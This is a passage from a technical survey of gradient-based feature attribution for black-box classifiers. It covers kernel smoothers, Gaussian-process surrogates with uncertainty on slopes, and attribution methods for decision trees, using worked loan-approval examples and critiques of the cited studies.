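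*Naive Penalized Spline Estimators of Derivatives Achieve Optimal Rates of Convergence* (2022) cites the standard recommendation that the degree of the local polynomial minus the order of the derivative should be odd, which means a quadratic fit for a slope. However, linear fits worked better for slopes as well in the simulations in *Local Polynomial Regression Based on Functional Data* (2011), because they were more stable in small samples. A full quadratic fit is impractical with many features anyway. It has 15 coefficients for the iris data and 33,153 for the digits, compared with 5 and 257 for a linear fit.

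### Many features and extra labels

Baehrens and colleagues use 100 digit images, which are too few to determine the 257 coefficients of even the linear fit. The kernel smoother returns a vector however few points it has, so the analyst cannot tell from its output that there are too few.

More features make the problem worse because fewer points lie close to any given input, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. Suppose the analyst creates new points by adding noise with a standard deviation of one bandwidth to every feature of z. The squared distance from z to a new point is then about dσ², which gives the point a weight of about e^(−d/2). This weight is 0.37 for two features, 0.14 for four and 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ for 256. The ratio B/(A + B) cancels any factor common to all the weights, but the weights also differ enormously from one another. With 256 features and 1,000 new points,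 the closest point typically counts several times as much as the next closest, so the smoother hardly averages. A much wider bandwidth evens out the weights, but the vector then approaches the difference between the overall class averages, which is nearly the same for every input.

*Nearest Neighbour Based Estimates of Gradients* (Ausset, Clémençon and Portier, 2020) bounds the error of gradients estimated by fitting a local linear model to the nearest neighbours. With n noisy observations and D features, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/(4+D)). Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better for all functions of the kind the paper considers. Halving this bound requires 2^(4+D) times as many observations, which is 64 times for two features, 256 times for four, and about 2 × 10⁷⁸ times for 256 pixels. The rate is for noisy samples of a smooth function, so it doesn't apply literally to a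 classifier's labels, but close neighbours are also scarce when the observations are labels.

Ausset and colleagues' own method adds a penalty that sets small slopes to zero, which helps when only a few features matter near the input. They tune the method by how well it predicts values because they cannot observe slopes. When they used the estimated slopes to choose which features a random forest should split on, the forest's error fell on all five data sets, by between 2 and 24 per cent. The largest improvement came from a data set with only 60 samples and was smaller than its margin of error. Choosing features to split on requires only a rough ranking, which is easier than estimating each slope accurately.

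When there are only a few features, the analyst can make up for a shortage of data by having the classifier label new points. These points can fill gaps in the data, extend past its edges and remove the correlation between income and debt. Rerunning the lender example with evenly spread queries and a bandwidth of 0.5 changes the kernel smoother's gradient from (0.068, 0.009) to (0.478, −0.239), whose components are in the correct ratio. With 256 features, extra labels help far less because no feasible number of points can fill the space.

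Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object to using invented points at all. They argue that people usually want to understand a model on the kind of data it was built for, and that its outputs on unrealistic inputs are irrelevant to this goal. Their method, DFAX, uses only real data and the model's stored predictions, so it requires no further queries. For each feature separately, it estimates how common the input's value is among points in the predicted class and subtracts how common it is among all other points, which gives a difference between two densities rather than a slope.

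Their deletion tests replaced features with random values and measured the model's remaining confidence, so lower scores are better. Over ten data sets, DFAX averaged 0.324, against 0.460 for the best competing method and 0.571 for deleting features in random order. They tuned the bandwidth by deleting and restoring features on separate inputs. The chosen values ranged from about 0.007 to 22 on standardised features, so no default bandwidth would have suited all ten data sets.

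However, restricting the points to real data makes it harder to separate the model's behaviour from patterns in the population. If the lender looked only at income, debt would still receive a DFAX score, because approved applicants would tend to have larger debts. Li and Ting acknowledge that methods with synthetic points have a different aim, which is to describe the model's behaviour over the whole input space, but they consider this of limited practical use. That behaviour matters to an applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would help. The answer depends on how the model responds when debt changes but income does not, and past applicants may include few such cases.

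## Gaussian processes as surrogates, with uncertainty for each attribution

Like a kernel smoother, a Gaussian process is a smooth surrogate, but it also gives a standard deviation for every slope. The standard deviation is large where the available black-box outputs barely constrain the slope, so an analyst can tell which attributions are well supported.

### Prior, kernel and posterior

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The analyst starts from a prior, which is the distribution before any data arrive. It consists of a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

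k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²))

Here τ is the prior standard deviation of the function at each input. The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before the function's values at them are nearly uncorrelated.

Conditioning the prior on n observed scores gives the posterior. Let y be the list of scores, K the n × n table of kernel values between the observed inputs, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each observed input, and ν² the variance of any noise in the scores. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance at x are

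m(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹k(x)

With α = (K + ν²I)⁻¹y, the mean is Σ αₙk(x, xₙ), a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the observed inputs. When there is no noise, the weights αₙ make the curve pass through the observed scores. The variance formula does not contain y, so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends on which inputs the analyst queried and not on their scores.

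### The derivative of a Gaussian process

The partial derivative of a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process, provided that the mean function has a continuous first derivative and the kernel k has continuous second derivatives. The slope over a small step h is the difference between two function values, divided by h. The two values are jointly normal, so the slope is normal too, and Butler and colleagues prove that under these conditions it stays normal as h shrinks to zero. The same argument covers slopes at several inputs at once. The derivative process has the derivative of the original mean as its mean, and its covariance is ∂²k/∂xᵢ∂xᵢ′.

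For the squared-exponential kernel, let gᵢ be the list of derivatives of the n bumps with respect to feature i. Its entries are k(x, xₙ)(xₙ,ᵢ − xᵢ)/ℓ². The posterior distribution of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x then has

mean gᵢᵀα

variance τ²/ℓ² − gᵢᵀ(K + ν²I)⁻¹gᵢ

Before any data arrive, each slope has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of τ/ℓ. The data reduce the variance by the second term.

For example, suppose a model with one feature returns a score of −1 at x = −1 and +1 at x = 1, without noise, and τ = ℓ = 1. The weights α are then −1.157 and 1.157. The table gives each posterior mean with its standard deviation.

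| Input x | Value | Slope | Probability that the slope is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 ± 0.59 | 1.40 ± 0.39 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.31 ± 0.96 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.16 ± 0.99 | −0.31 ± 0.96 | 37% |

At x = 3 the slope of the posterior mean has the opposite sign from the trend in the data, because the mean falls back towards zero far from the data. The two-point support vector machine in the previous section has the same fault, since the posterior mean is 1.157 times its score. But the Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation for the slope, which at x = 3 is three times the size of the slope. An analyst who reads both numbers will conclude that the sign there is unknown.

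In the row for x = 1, the analyst knows the score exactly, but the slope is about as uncertain as at x = 3, because one value gives no information about how the function changes there. At x = 0, halfway between the two queries, the value is uncertain but the slope is fairly well determined. A narrow interval around a surrogate's prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that its gradient is reliable.

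### Explaining the process itself or another model

Researchers use Gaussian processes in two ways, and the standard deviation means something different in each. Often the Gaussian process is the predictor, trained on real outcomes. The gradient of its posterior mean can be computed exactly, so there is no uncertainty about how the features influence its predictions. The standard deviation describes uncertainty about the real-world relationship, for instance between a molecule's structure and its toxicity. Baehrens and colleagues used Gaussian processes this way in their main application. Butler and colleagues also did so, as did Seitz (2022) in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*.

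The other use is to fit a Gaussian process to a second model's outputs. If that model is differentiable, it has a definite gradient at the input, and the standard deviation reflects the analyst's uncertainty about that gradient, given the kernel and the queries so far. Palar and colleagues describe a surrogate's uncertainty as aleatoric, meaning randomness in the outcomes themselves. For a model that always returns the same output for the same query, the uncertainty is better described as epistemic, meaning that more queries would remove it.

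Suppose the website returns the lender's probability of approval, and the analyst wants its gradient at (1, 1). Four queries are enough for a first estimate. With debt at 1, incomes of 0.5 and 1.5 give probabilities of 0.500 and 0.881. With income at 1, debts of 0.5 and 1.5 give 0.818 and 0.622. A Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1, a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5 estimates the slope as 0.427 ± 0.051 for income and −0.219 ± 0.051 for debt. The true values, 0.393 and −0.197, are both within one standard deviation of the estimates.

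The analyst could have calculated the ±0.051 before sending any queries, because it depends only on the kernel and the positions of the queries. Moving the four queries closer, to a distance of 0.1, would give 0.395 ± 0.002 for income. But if the website rounds to three decimals, rounding alone can shift this slope by 0.005, so the analyst should include a noise variance ν² to account for it.

BayesLIME gives intervals for the slope of a linear fit over a neighbourhood of fixed width. The Gaussian process estimates the slope at the input itself, and its estimate approaches the true derivative of a smooth model as the number of nearby queries grows.

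### Class probabilities

A Gaussian process classifier places the prior on a hidden score f and converts the score into a probability with a link function. Class labels are not normally distributed around f, so the exact posterior is not Gaussian, and the software substitutes a Gaussian approximation with mean m and variance v. Baehrens and colleagues used Φ, the normal distribution function, as the link. Averaging over the uncertain score gives

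p(x) = Φ(u), where u = m/√(1 + v)

and the chain rule gives the explanation vector

∇p = φ(u) · [∇m/√(1 + v) − m∇v/(2(1 + v)^(3/2))]

where φ is the standard normal density.

The term with ∇m is the effect of the features on the expected score, and the term with ∇v comes from changes in uncertainty. If the expected score stays at 1 while its variance grows from 0 to 1, the probability falls from 0.84 to 0.76. A feature that only moves the input away from the training data can therefore receive a negative gradient without affecting the expected score.

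Baehrens and colleagues noticed a related effect at the edge of their data. Far from all training points, the probability returns to 0.5, so where the model predicts the negative class, the explanation vectors near the edge point outwards, away from the data and from the positive class. They considered this harmless because the vectors are very short there. That is reasonable when the analyst looks for the largest gradients over many inputs, but not when the analyst rescales the vector of a single unusual input to unit length or reads only its signs.

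Seitz used the logistic function g as the link. The slope of the class probability is then g′(f) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, a product of two correlated random quantities whose distribution has no simple formula. Seitz therefore approximated only the mean, with a second-order Taylor expansion. Writing mᵢ and vᵢ for the partial derivatives of m and v, the result is

E[∂g(f)/∂xᵢ] ≈ g′(m)mᵢ + ½v · g‴(m)mᵢ + ½vᵢ · g″(m)

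Seitz's printed formula has a further term, but it should be zero because the expansion is around the mean.

Because the average of a derivative is the derivative of the average, Seitz's mean explanation is the gradient of the predicted class probability. Baehrens and colleagues computed the same quantity, and with their link function it needs no Taylor expansion. An analyst can also recover the missing uncertainty by explaining the log-odds. With the logistic link, the log-odds are the hidden score, whose slope has the normal distribution given earlier, so each feature gets a standard deviation without further approximation. Because the link function always increases, the chance that a feature raises the class probability is the same as the chance that it raises the hidden score.

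Seitz tried the method on two data sets. For Boston house prices, with 13 features, the main positive influence under integrated gradients was the number of rooms, and the main negative one was the share of lower-status residents. Seitz judged this reasonable from a layman's point of view. For handwritten 0s and 1s, the images suggested that the classifier relies on whether the centre of the picture is white. With a baseline of zero, though, the black centre of a handwritten 0 would receive no attribution. Neither experiment compares the explanations with a known answer, so both are only demonstrations.

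### The mutagenicity study

Baehrens and colleagues had already tested a Gaussian process classifier's gradients against established knowledge. Drug developers need compounds that do not cause mutations in DNA, and the Ames test is the standard laboratory check. The data were Ames results for 6,512 compounds, each described by how many times it contained each of 142 molecular substructures. The classifier was trained on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested on the other 4,512. The area under the ROC curve was 84 per cent, meaning that the classifier scored a random mutagenic compound higher than a random non-mutagenic one 84 per cent of the time.

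They computed an explanation vector for every test compound and compared the gradients with a list of toxic and detoxifying substructures that chemists published in 2005. Nine of the ten toxic substructures among the features had mostly positive gradients, so adding them raised the predicted probability of mutagenicity. All five detoxifying substructures had mostly negative gradients.

Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 features by their average gradient to see whether someone without the list could have found these substructures. The mean rank was 19 for the nine toxic substructures and 138 for the five detoxifying ones, where the maximum possible for five features is 140.

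The tenth toxic substructure, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds contained it, and Baehrens and colleagues attribute the low rank to having too few of them in the training set. Standardising the features may also have lowered its rank, because each gradient is then measured per standard deviation of the substructure's count. That standard deviation is small for a rare substructure, so the gradient can be small even if a single copy has a strong effect. The study did not report standard deviations for the gradients. They would have been useful here, because the uncertainty of a slope stays close to its prior value when the training compounds hardly differ in that feature.

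A global ranking would have missed an exception among the steroids. Epoxide, a ring of two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, is a known toxic substructure. Its gradient was positive for almost all non-steroids that contained it, but just below zero for almost all steroids that did. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxide. The gradients for another substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed weaker in steroids. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this in the pharmaceutical literature, so it is a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

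This study is better evidence than the iris and digit experiments, because the toxic substructures were known independently and ten further random splits of the data gave similar results. It tests the classifier and the explanation together, so if the gradients had disagreed with the chemistry, either could have been wrong. It does not test surrogates, because the gradients came directly from the predictor.

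### Integrated gradients of a Gaussian process

Integrated gradients consists of differentiating, averaging along a line and scaling, and each of these operations keeps a normal distribution normal. Butler and colleagues used this to prove that the integrated gradients of a Gaussian process are Gaussian processes too. With baseline x̃ and γ(t) = x̃ + t(x − x̃), the attribution of feature i has

mean (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) dt

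variance (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ c(γ(s), γ(t)) ds dt

where c is the posterior covariance between the slopes at two points on the line.

Seitz had called solving this double integral "tedious at best and impossible at worst" and used a sum over points instead. Butler and colleagues solved it for the squared-exponential kernel. The squared distance from γ(t) to a stored point is quadratic in t, so the slope of the kernel centered at that point, taken along the line, is a Gaussian in t times a linear function of t. Its integral can be written using only exponentials and the error function, which standard software provides. The mean attribution is the sum of these integrals, weighted by α.

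Completeness holds for every function that the Gaussian process could produce, so the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x̃), and their sum has the same uncertainty as this difference. In the two-point example, the attribution from −1 to 1 is 2 with a standard deviation of zero, although the slopes along the way are uncertain. An analyst explaining another model should therefore query it at both the input and the baseline, so that the total is known exactly and only its division among the features is uncertain.

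Butler and colleagues used the Gaussian process as the predictor in their experiments. The first experiment used 500 noisy samples of sin(x₁)sin(2x₂), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The standard deviations of the attributions to x₁ and x₂ grew from zero as the input moved away from the baseline. They also used medical data with 30 features per patient to predict how long breast cancer patients would remain disease-free, and compared each patient with the average. Only a few features received substantial attributions, and larger attributions had larger uncertainty.

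In an example on house prices in Taipei, a greater than average distance from the metro lowered the predicted price of one house. The attributions were the same with and without rescaling the features, which confirms a mathematical property of integrated gradients but does not test whether the attributions are accurate.

On a wine-quality data set with 11 features, they compared the exact formula with numerical integration. The sum used in the original integrated gradients paper, which takes the slope at the end of each step, converged to the exact attribution as the number of steps grew, but needed more steps for inputs far from the baseline. The trapezoid rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each step, was much more accurate. They also report good results for Simpson's rule, but the formula they print is the trapezoid rule with steps half as long.

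In the loan model, for the applicant at (5, 1), the trapezoid rule with 20 steps gives total attributions of 0.49987, against 0.444 for the usual sum and a true value of 0.49988. The trapezoid rule is unusually accurate here because the integrand is flat at both ends of the line. In general, doubling the number of steps halves the error of the usual sum and quarters that of the trapezoid rule. The trapezoid rule can replace the usual sum for any differentiable model, with or without a Gaussian process.

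Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, extended the approach to interactions by applying integrated gradients twice. The second application divides each feature's attribution among all the features. If the features act separately, every attribution to a pair of different features is zero. Butler et al. fitted a Gaussian process to 500 noisy samples of a known function of eight features, 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈, and recovered the correct pairs and triples. Because the function was known, the result is also decent evidence for Gaussian processes as surrogates, at least for a smooth function of a few inputs.

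The attribution to a feature paired with itself can be nonzero even when that feature has no effect on its own. For the product x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, the pairs (x₁, x₁) and (x₁, x₂) each receive a quarter of the total attribution.

### Choosing the kernel

The standard deviation is only as reliable as the kernel. The next table gives the slope at x = 0 in the two-point example for three length-scales.

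| Length-scale ℓ | Slope at 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 ± 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.40 ± 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.12 ± 0.05 |

The estimate for ℓ = 1 lies more than five standard deviations from the one for ℓ = 2. Analysts usually choose the length-scale that makes the observed scores most probable, but the probability of observing these two scores varies by a factor of less than four across the three kernels. Until more queries narrow the choice, a single fitted length-scale understates the uncertainty, and the analyst should at least compare the slopes across several plausible values.

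Many analysts give each feature its own length-scale ℓᵢ, a technique called automatic relevance determination. The prior standard deviation of the slope along feature i is then τ/ℓᵢ, so a long length-scale makes the slope small and apparently certain. This is right if the feature is irrelevant, but misleading if the feature varied too little in the data for the fit to detect its effect. Butler and colleagues attribute the small number of important features in their cancer example to this kernel.

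A smooth kernel can also be the wrong assumption. Suppose the queried model is a step function that returns −1 below zero and +1 above it. With queries at −1 and 1, the Gaussian process gives a slope of 1.40 ± 0.39 at the step. With queries at −0.1 and 0.1, it gives 10.05 ± 0.004. The interval narrows as the queries approach the step, even though the function has no derivative there. Refitting τ to the two outputs raises the standard deviation only to 0.03. For label-only models, a Gaussian process classifier is the better choice because it treats the outputs as classes rather than exact values of a smooth function, although its slopes still describe a smooth surrogate for the step.

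### Cost and many features

Fitting an exact Gaussian process to n answers requires solving a system of n equations. The work grows as n³, so doubling the number of queries multiplies it by eight. After fitting, computing the mean slope at a new input takes one pass through the stored points, while computing its variance takes on the order of n² operations per feature.

Sparse approximations reduce the computation required. Seitz used one that summarises the data with a smaller set of artificial points, whose positions and values are learned during training. The variances in the Boston experiment were low, which Seitz explained by the method's known tendency to understate uncertainty. Seitz suggested that they might still be used to compare features, if the understatement is the same for all of them.

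Butler and colleagues tested an approximation that replaces the kernel with randomly chosen sine and cosine waves. Adding waves brought its attributions closer to the exact ones, but some bias often remained. Because both approximations affect the standard deviation or the estimate itself, an analyst with a few thousand queries has good reason to use the exact method.

A large number of features is harder to handle than a large number of queries. The mean gradient is a weighted sum of the differences xₙ − x, so it has no component perpendicular to all of them. In any such perpendicular direction, the slope has mean zero and standard deviation τ/ℓ, the same as with no data. With 100 queried images of 256 pixels each, this is true of at least 156 independent directions. A kernel smoother has the same limitation.

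Extending the four-query design to the photographs in the GEEX experiments would take two queries for each of a photograph's 268,203 inputs, and the matrix K alone would occupy about 2.3 terabytes. Describing an image by a few dozen patches instead makes a Gaussian process practical, as a later section explains.

### Uncertainty from the decision boundary

In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) fitted a Gaussian process to finished explanations instead of to the classifier's outputs. The explanations can come from any attribution method. Their method, GPEC, measures how much the explanations of nearby inputs help predict the explanation of a new one. Where the boundary between classes is complex, two similar inputs can have very different gradients, so GPEC should report high uncertainty.

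GPEC builds this idea into its kernel. It samples points on the decision boundary and measures the distances between them *along* the boundary. The similarity of two boundary points decreases with this distance. The similarity of two inputs is an average of the similarities between pairs of boundary points, with more weight on those close to either input. On a straight boundary like the lender's, the distance along the boundary is the ordinary distance. On a winding boundary, the distance is longer and the similarity lower. Hill and colleagues proved that bending a piecewise flat boundary always reduces the similarity.

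They tested GPEC on classifiers trained with increasing regularization, which penalises complexity and should simplify the decision boundary. For the two image data sets, the regularization is a penalty on the network's weights. The table shows how the average uncertainty changed from the weakest to the strongest setting. The ordinary kernel ignores the decision boundary.

| Data set | GPEC | Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel | BayesLIME |
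|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 to 1.158 | 0.498 to 0.467 | 0.097 to 0.095 |
| Online Shoppers | 0.209 to 0.092 | 3.699 to 3.730 | 0.098 to 0.093 |
| German Credit | 2.665 to 0.250 | 0.330 to 2.533 | 0.085 to 0.045 |
| MNIST | 0.236 to 0.078 | 4.00 to 3.99 | 2.452 to 0.737 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.378 to 0.063 | 3.98 to 3.99 | 2.605 to 0.666 |

GPEC's uncertainty fell on every data set, as intended. BayesLIME's fell by a similar proportion on the image data. Hill and colleagues suggest this is because regularization also makes the explanations more stable. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, GPEC's uncertainty fell only from 0.029 to 0.028.

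After training, GPEC took 12.9 seconds for 100 MNIST images, compared with 41,832 seconds for BayesLIME. GPEC's time excludes its training stage, when it searches for the boundary. Hill and colleagues consider this search the method's main limitation, because a quick search may give a poor or biased sample of boundary points.

GPEC's uncertainty estimate measures how much a plain gradient might differ from the gradients at nearby inputs. It is not an error bar for the gradient itself, which has one exact value at each input. If the explanations contain no sampling noise, the variance formula gives every feature the same uncertainty, so it cannot show that the sign for income is reliable but the sign for debt is not. The derivative of a Gaussian process fitted to the classifier's scores can show this. GPEC is more useful as a warning that small changes to an applicant's details might produce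 a different explanation.

### Engineering simulation

Engineers have long fitted Gaussian processes to simulations that take hours to run. In a 2026 survey, Palar and colleagues give several reasons why the method suits explanation. A Gaussian process is smooth, unlike a random forest, whose output changes in steps. It also provides uncertainty estimates, and for some surrogates an analyst can compute sensitivity measures from a formula instead of by sampling. They stress that a surrogate must first be accurate, and that smoothness is not always an advantage. A random forest outperformed Gaussian processes in one antenna design problem with 13 inputs.

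A surrogate is unnecessary for local explanations when the simulator can supply its own derivatives. Palar and colleagues point to adjoint methods, which solve a second set of equations to obtain the derivatives, and to automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the program. Many industrial simulators offer neither method.

Some recent work fits Gaussian process classifiers to tests that return only a class. *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) models whether a controller's settings meet their specifications. It chooses new experiments only in a neighbourhood that past operating data support, which keeps the surrogate away from regions like x = 3 in the two-point example. *ACE* uses the same kind of surrogate for black-box classifiers and uses its uncertainty to choose the next query. Both methods search for changes that would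 alter the outcome. Their surrogates are differentiable, but neither method computes attributions.

*Modernizing full posterior inference for surrogate modeling of categorical-output simulation experiments* (2025) applies Gaussian process classification to simulations, including one of pairs of black holes. It reduces the computation with the Vecchia approximation, which conditions each value on a limited number of others. In a test with a box-shaped region of successes, the predicted probability was most uncertain along the edges of the box, where the gradient is also most informative. The standard deviation of the slope is therefore the appropriate filter for explanations, because discarding those with uncertain predictions would remove the ones that matter most.

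Engineers often also want a global ranking of the inputs, which some methods compute by averaging squared slopes over the design space. With a Gaussian process, the expected squared slope at an input is the square of the mean slope plus the variance of the slope. At x = 3 in the two-point example, this is 0.10 + 0.93 = 1.02 after rounding, so about nine-tenths of the apparent sensitivity comes from uncertainty about the slope. Averaging only the squared means avoids this inflation but treats unexplored regions as flat. Reporting the two parts separately shows whether an input ranks high because it affects the simulation or because too few runs have been done to rule it out.

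## Decision trees and other models with jumps

The thresholds in a decision tree give the exact positions of its jumps, whereas kernel smoothers and Gaussian process classifiers must query a model to find its jumps. Two methods use these thresholds to produce attributions where the tree's gradient gives none.

Suppose the lender approves an applicant only if income, x₁, exceeds 0.5 and savings, x₂, exceed 0.25. The tree returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The two thresholds divide applicants into four rectangles with a constant output in each, so the gradient is zero except at the jumps, as it is for any tree. Combining hundreds of trees makes the rectangles smaller, but a sum of constants is still constant, so the gradient remains zero between jumps.

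Ordinary integrated gradients therefore fail. On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to an applicant at (1, 1), savings pass their threshold a quarter of the way along, but the output stays at 0 because income is still too low. Halfway along, income passes its threshold and the output jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient is zero everywhere else on the line, so the integral is zero and both features receive zero attribution, even though the output rose by 1. This violates completeness, whose proof requires a function of bounded steepness.

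### Finite differences on a step function

Replacing the derivative with a finite difference does not help. A step of size h gives a slope of zero unless it crosses a threshold, in which case the slope is the jump divided by h. For an applicant with ample savings and an income of 0.495, a step of 0.01 gives an income slope of 100. At an income of 0.48 or 0.51, the slope is 0. Smaller steps make the non-zero slopes rarer and larger. With h = 0.001, only incomes between 0.499 and 0.5 give a non-zero slope, and it is 1,000.

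The errors also affect integrated gradients. With 20 evenly spaced points on the line to (1, 1) and steps of 0.01, one point has an income of exactly 0.5 and a slope of 100. Averaging over the 20 points gives income an attribution of 5, although the output changed by only 1. If the threshold were 0.48, no step would cross it and income's attribution would be 0.

Averages over many applicants are more meaningful because the large slopes are rare, which offsets their size. If everyone has enough savings and incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about one applicant in a hundred gets a slope of 100, and the average is about 1. However, the average has a standard error of 0.1 even with 10,000 applicants, and it doesn't explain any individual decision.

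In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) used finite differences to explain a model that searches chip designs for malicious circuits. The model consisted of 100 trees built with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. For each logic gate, they added 0.01 to each of five features in turn and divided the change in predicted probability by 0.01. Each explanation took 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 1.10 milliseconds for SHAP, a library that computes Shapley values. They therefore claim that gradients are about seven times faster.

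The timing is credible, but the slopes may be uninformative. All five features are whole numbers. One counts the inputs to nearby gates, and the others count the logic levels between a gate and the closest memory element, chip input or chip output. A tree trained on whole numbers normally has its thresholds at whole numbers or halfway between them, and XGBoost treats a value equal to the threshold as above it. Raising a count from 3 to 3.01 therefore crosses no threshold and leaves the tree's output unchanged. Whitten and colleagues don't mention rescaling the features, and without rescaling, nearly every slope should be exactly zero.

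Whitten and colleagues conclude that the gradient matches SHAP's rankings, but they do not report a correlation between the two. They do compare LIME and SHAP gate by gate, and the rank correlation is only 0.30. SHAP ranks the distance to a chip output first, while the leading feature listed for the gradient is the number of gate inputs, at 62.83 per cent. A method that retrieves similar training examples and computes no gradients has nearly the same figure, 62.8 per cent, so the figure may describe the classifier that both methods share. Whitten and colleagues suggest screening gates with gradients and applying SHAP to those flagged, but SHAP took only about 13 seconds for all 11,392 test gates.

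### Softening each split

One remedy keeps the tree's structure and replaces each hard split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, used it to search for counterfactual examples, which are small changes to an input that alter a tree ensemble's decision. In an ordinary tree, a node is active if its parent is active and the input passes the test that leads to it. In the softened tree, activation is a number between 0 and 1. For a node that requires x_i > θ, it is

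activation = (activation of parent) × 1/(1 + e^(−κ(x_i − θ)))

The node for x_i ≤ θ receives the rest of the parent's activation. The root's activation is 1, and the tree's output is the sum of the leaf values, each weighted by its leaf's activation. For an ensemble that picks the class with the largest total, a softmax over the totals replaces that choice.

The sharpness κ sets how quickly each sigmoid rises. As κ increases, the softened tree approaches the original, but its slopes shrink toward zero away from the thresholds. The table shows this for the applicant at (1, 1), for whom the lender's tree returns 1.

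| Sharpness κ | Softened output at (1, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1) | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 | (0.321, 0.218) | (0.284, 0.212) |
| 5 | 0.903 | (0.342, 0.104) | (0.614, 0.272) |
| 10 | 0.993 | (0.066, 0.005) | (0.839, 0.153) |
| 50 | 1.000 | (7 × 10⁻¹⁰, 3 × 10⁻¹⁵) | (1.000, 0.00004) |

The ratio between the two slopes also changes, from about 1.5 at κ = 2 to 12 at κ = 10. A sigmoid's slope falls off exponentially with distance from its threshold, and the applicant is 0.5 above the income threshold but 0.75 above the savings threshold. When κ is large, ranking features by the softened tree's gradient therefore mainly reflects which threshold is closest. Integrated gradients are less affected because the line they follow passes through the steep parts of the sigmoids.

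The softened version of a deep tree needs sharper splits to stay close to the original. If an input passes eight tests and each sigmoid gives 0.95, the correct leaf has an activation of only 0.66. Across the settings Lucic and colleagues tested, the softened ensemble predicted the same class as the original for 70 to 95 per cent of inputs. They had tuned the sharpness to find close counterfactuals, not to match the original ensemble.

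That level of agreement is acceptable for finding counterfactuals, because the slopes only guide the search and the original ensemble determines whether the decision has changed. The method found a valid counterfactual for every input. On average, its counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs than those of Feature Tweaking, an earlier method for trees, in 20 of 36 comparisons and farther in 8. An attribution can't be checked this way, because the original tree has no slopes to compare it with.

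A counterfactual also does not reliably show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the model's output. For one loan applicant, the search raised the percentage of accounts with a balance when it used one distance measure and lowered it when it used another, and both counterfactuals changed the decision.

In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, the thesis that includes this method, Lučić (2022) argues that people often have full access to the model they want to explain and can use it. For trees, that access allows a cleaner form of softening. Each sigmoid equals the probability that the feature passes its test after random noise is added, so softening resembles random smoothing, but the two differ when a path tests one feature twice. For example, if a leaf requires an income between 0.4 and 0.6, the applicant's income is 0.5, and κ = 10, the noisy income falls in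 that range with probability 0.46, but the product of the two sigmoids is 0.53. Since every leaf covers a box, an analyst can instead multiply each leaf's value by the exact probability that the noisy input lands in its box, and add up the results. This gives the smoothed model and its gradient without sampling error.

### Crediting each jump to a feature

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, leave the jumps in place and extend integrated gradients to include them. The method has three steps:

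1. Collect the thresholds from all the trees and find where the line from the baseline to the input crosses each one.
2. Between crossings, integrate the gradient as usual. For a model made only of trees, this contributes nothing.
3. At each crossing, credit the jump in the output to the feature whose threshold the line crosses.

The credits add up to the full change in output, which restores completeness. In the lender's tree, the output stays the same when savings cross their threshold and jumps by 1 when income crosses its threshold, so income receives a credit of 1 and savings receive 0. The softened tree's attributions approach these values as κ grows. Merrill and colleagues also motivate their rule as a limit of increasingly steep smooth functions. They point out that other sequences of smooth functions can have different limits, so they use axioms to select one.

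The line may also cross k thresholds at once, at a corner where 2^k boxes meet. The rule then computes Shapley values from the outputs in those boxes. If the output changes only when all k features have crossed their thresholds, each feature receives 1/k of the jump. For an applicant at (1, 0.5), the line from (0, 0) crosses both thresholds at its midpoint, and each feature receives ½.

Although the tree approves all three applicants for the same reasons, small differences between them produce very different explanations. When savings are 0.51, income crosses its threshold last and receives all the credit, but when savings are 0.49, savings cross last and receive it instead.

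Merrill and colleagues found that typically at most a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one threshold. Corners are much more common with yes/no features coded as 0 and 1, because trees usually split them at 0.5 and the line crosses all those thresholds at its midpoint. If 20 such features differ from the baseline, the corner rule requires about a million boxes.

They claim that theirs is the only method that satisfies their axioms. Their proof relies on the 2017 uniqueness claim for integrated gradients, which later work found to be faulty. The proof also covers only thresholds on single features, so it does not apply to a rule such as 2x₁ − x₂ > 0.

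### Mixed ensembles in credit scoring

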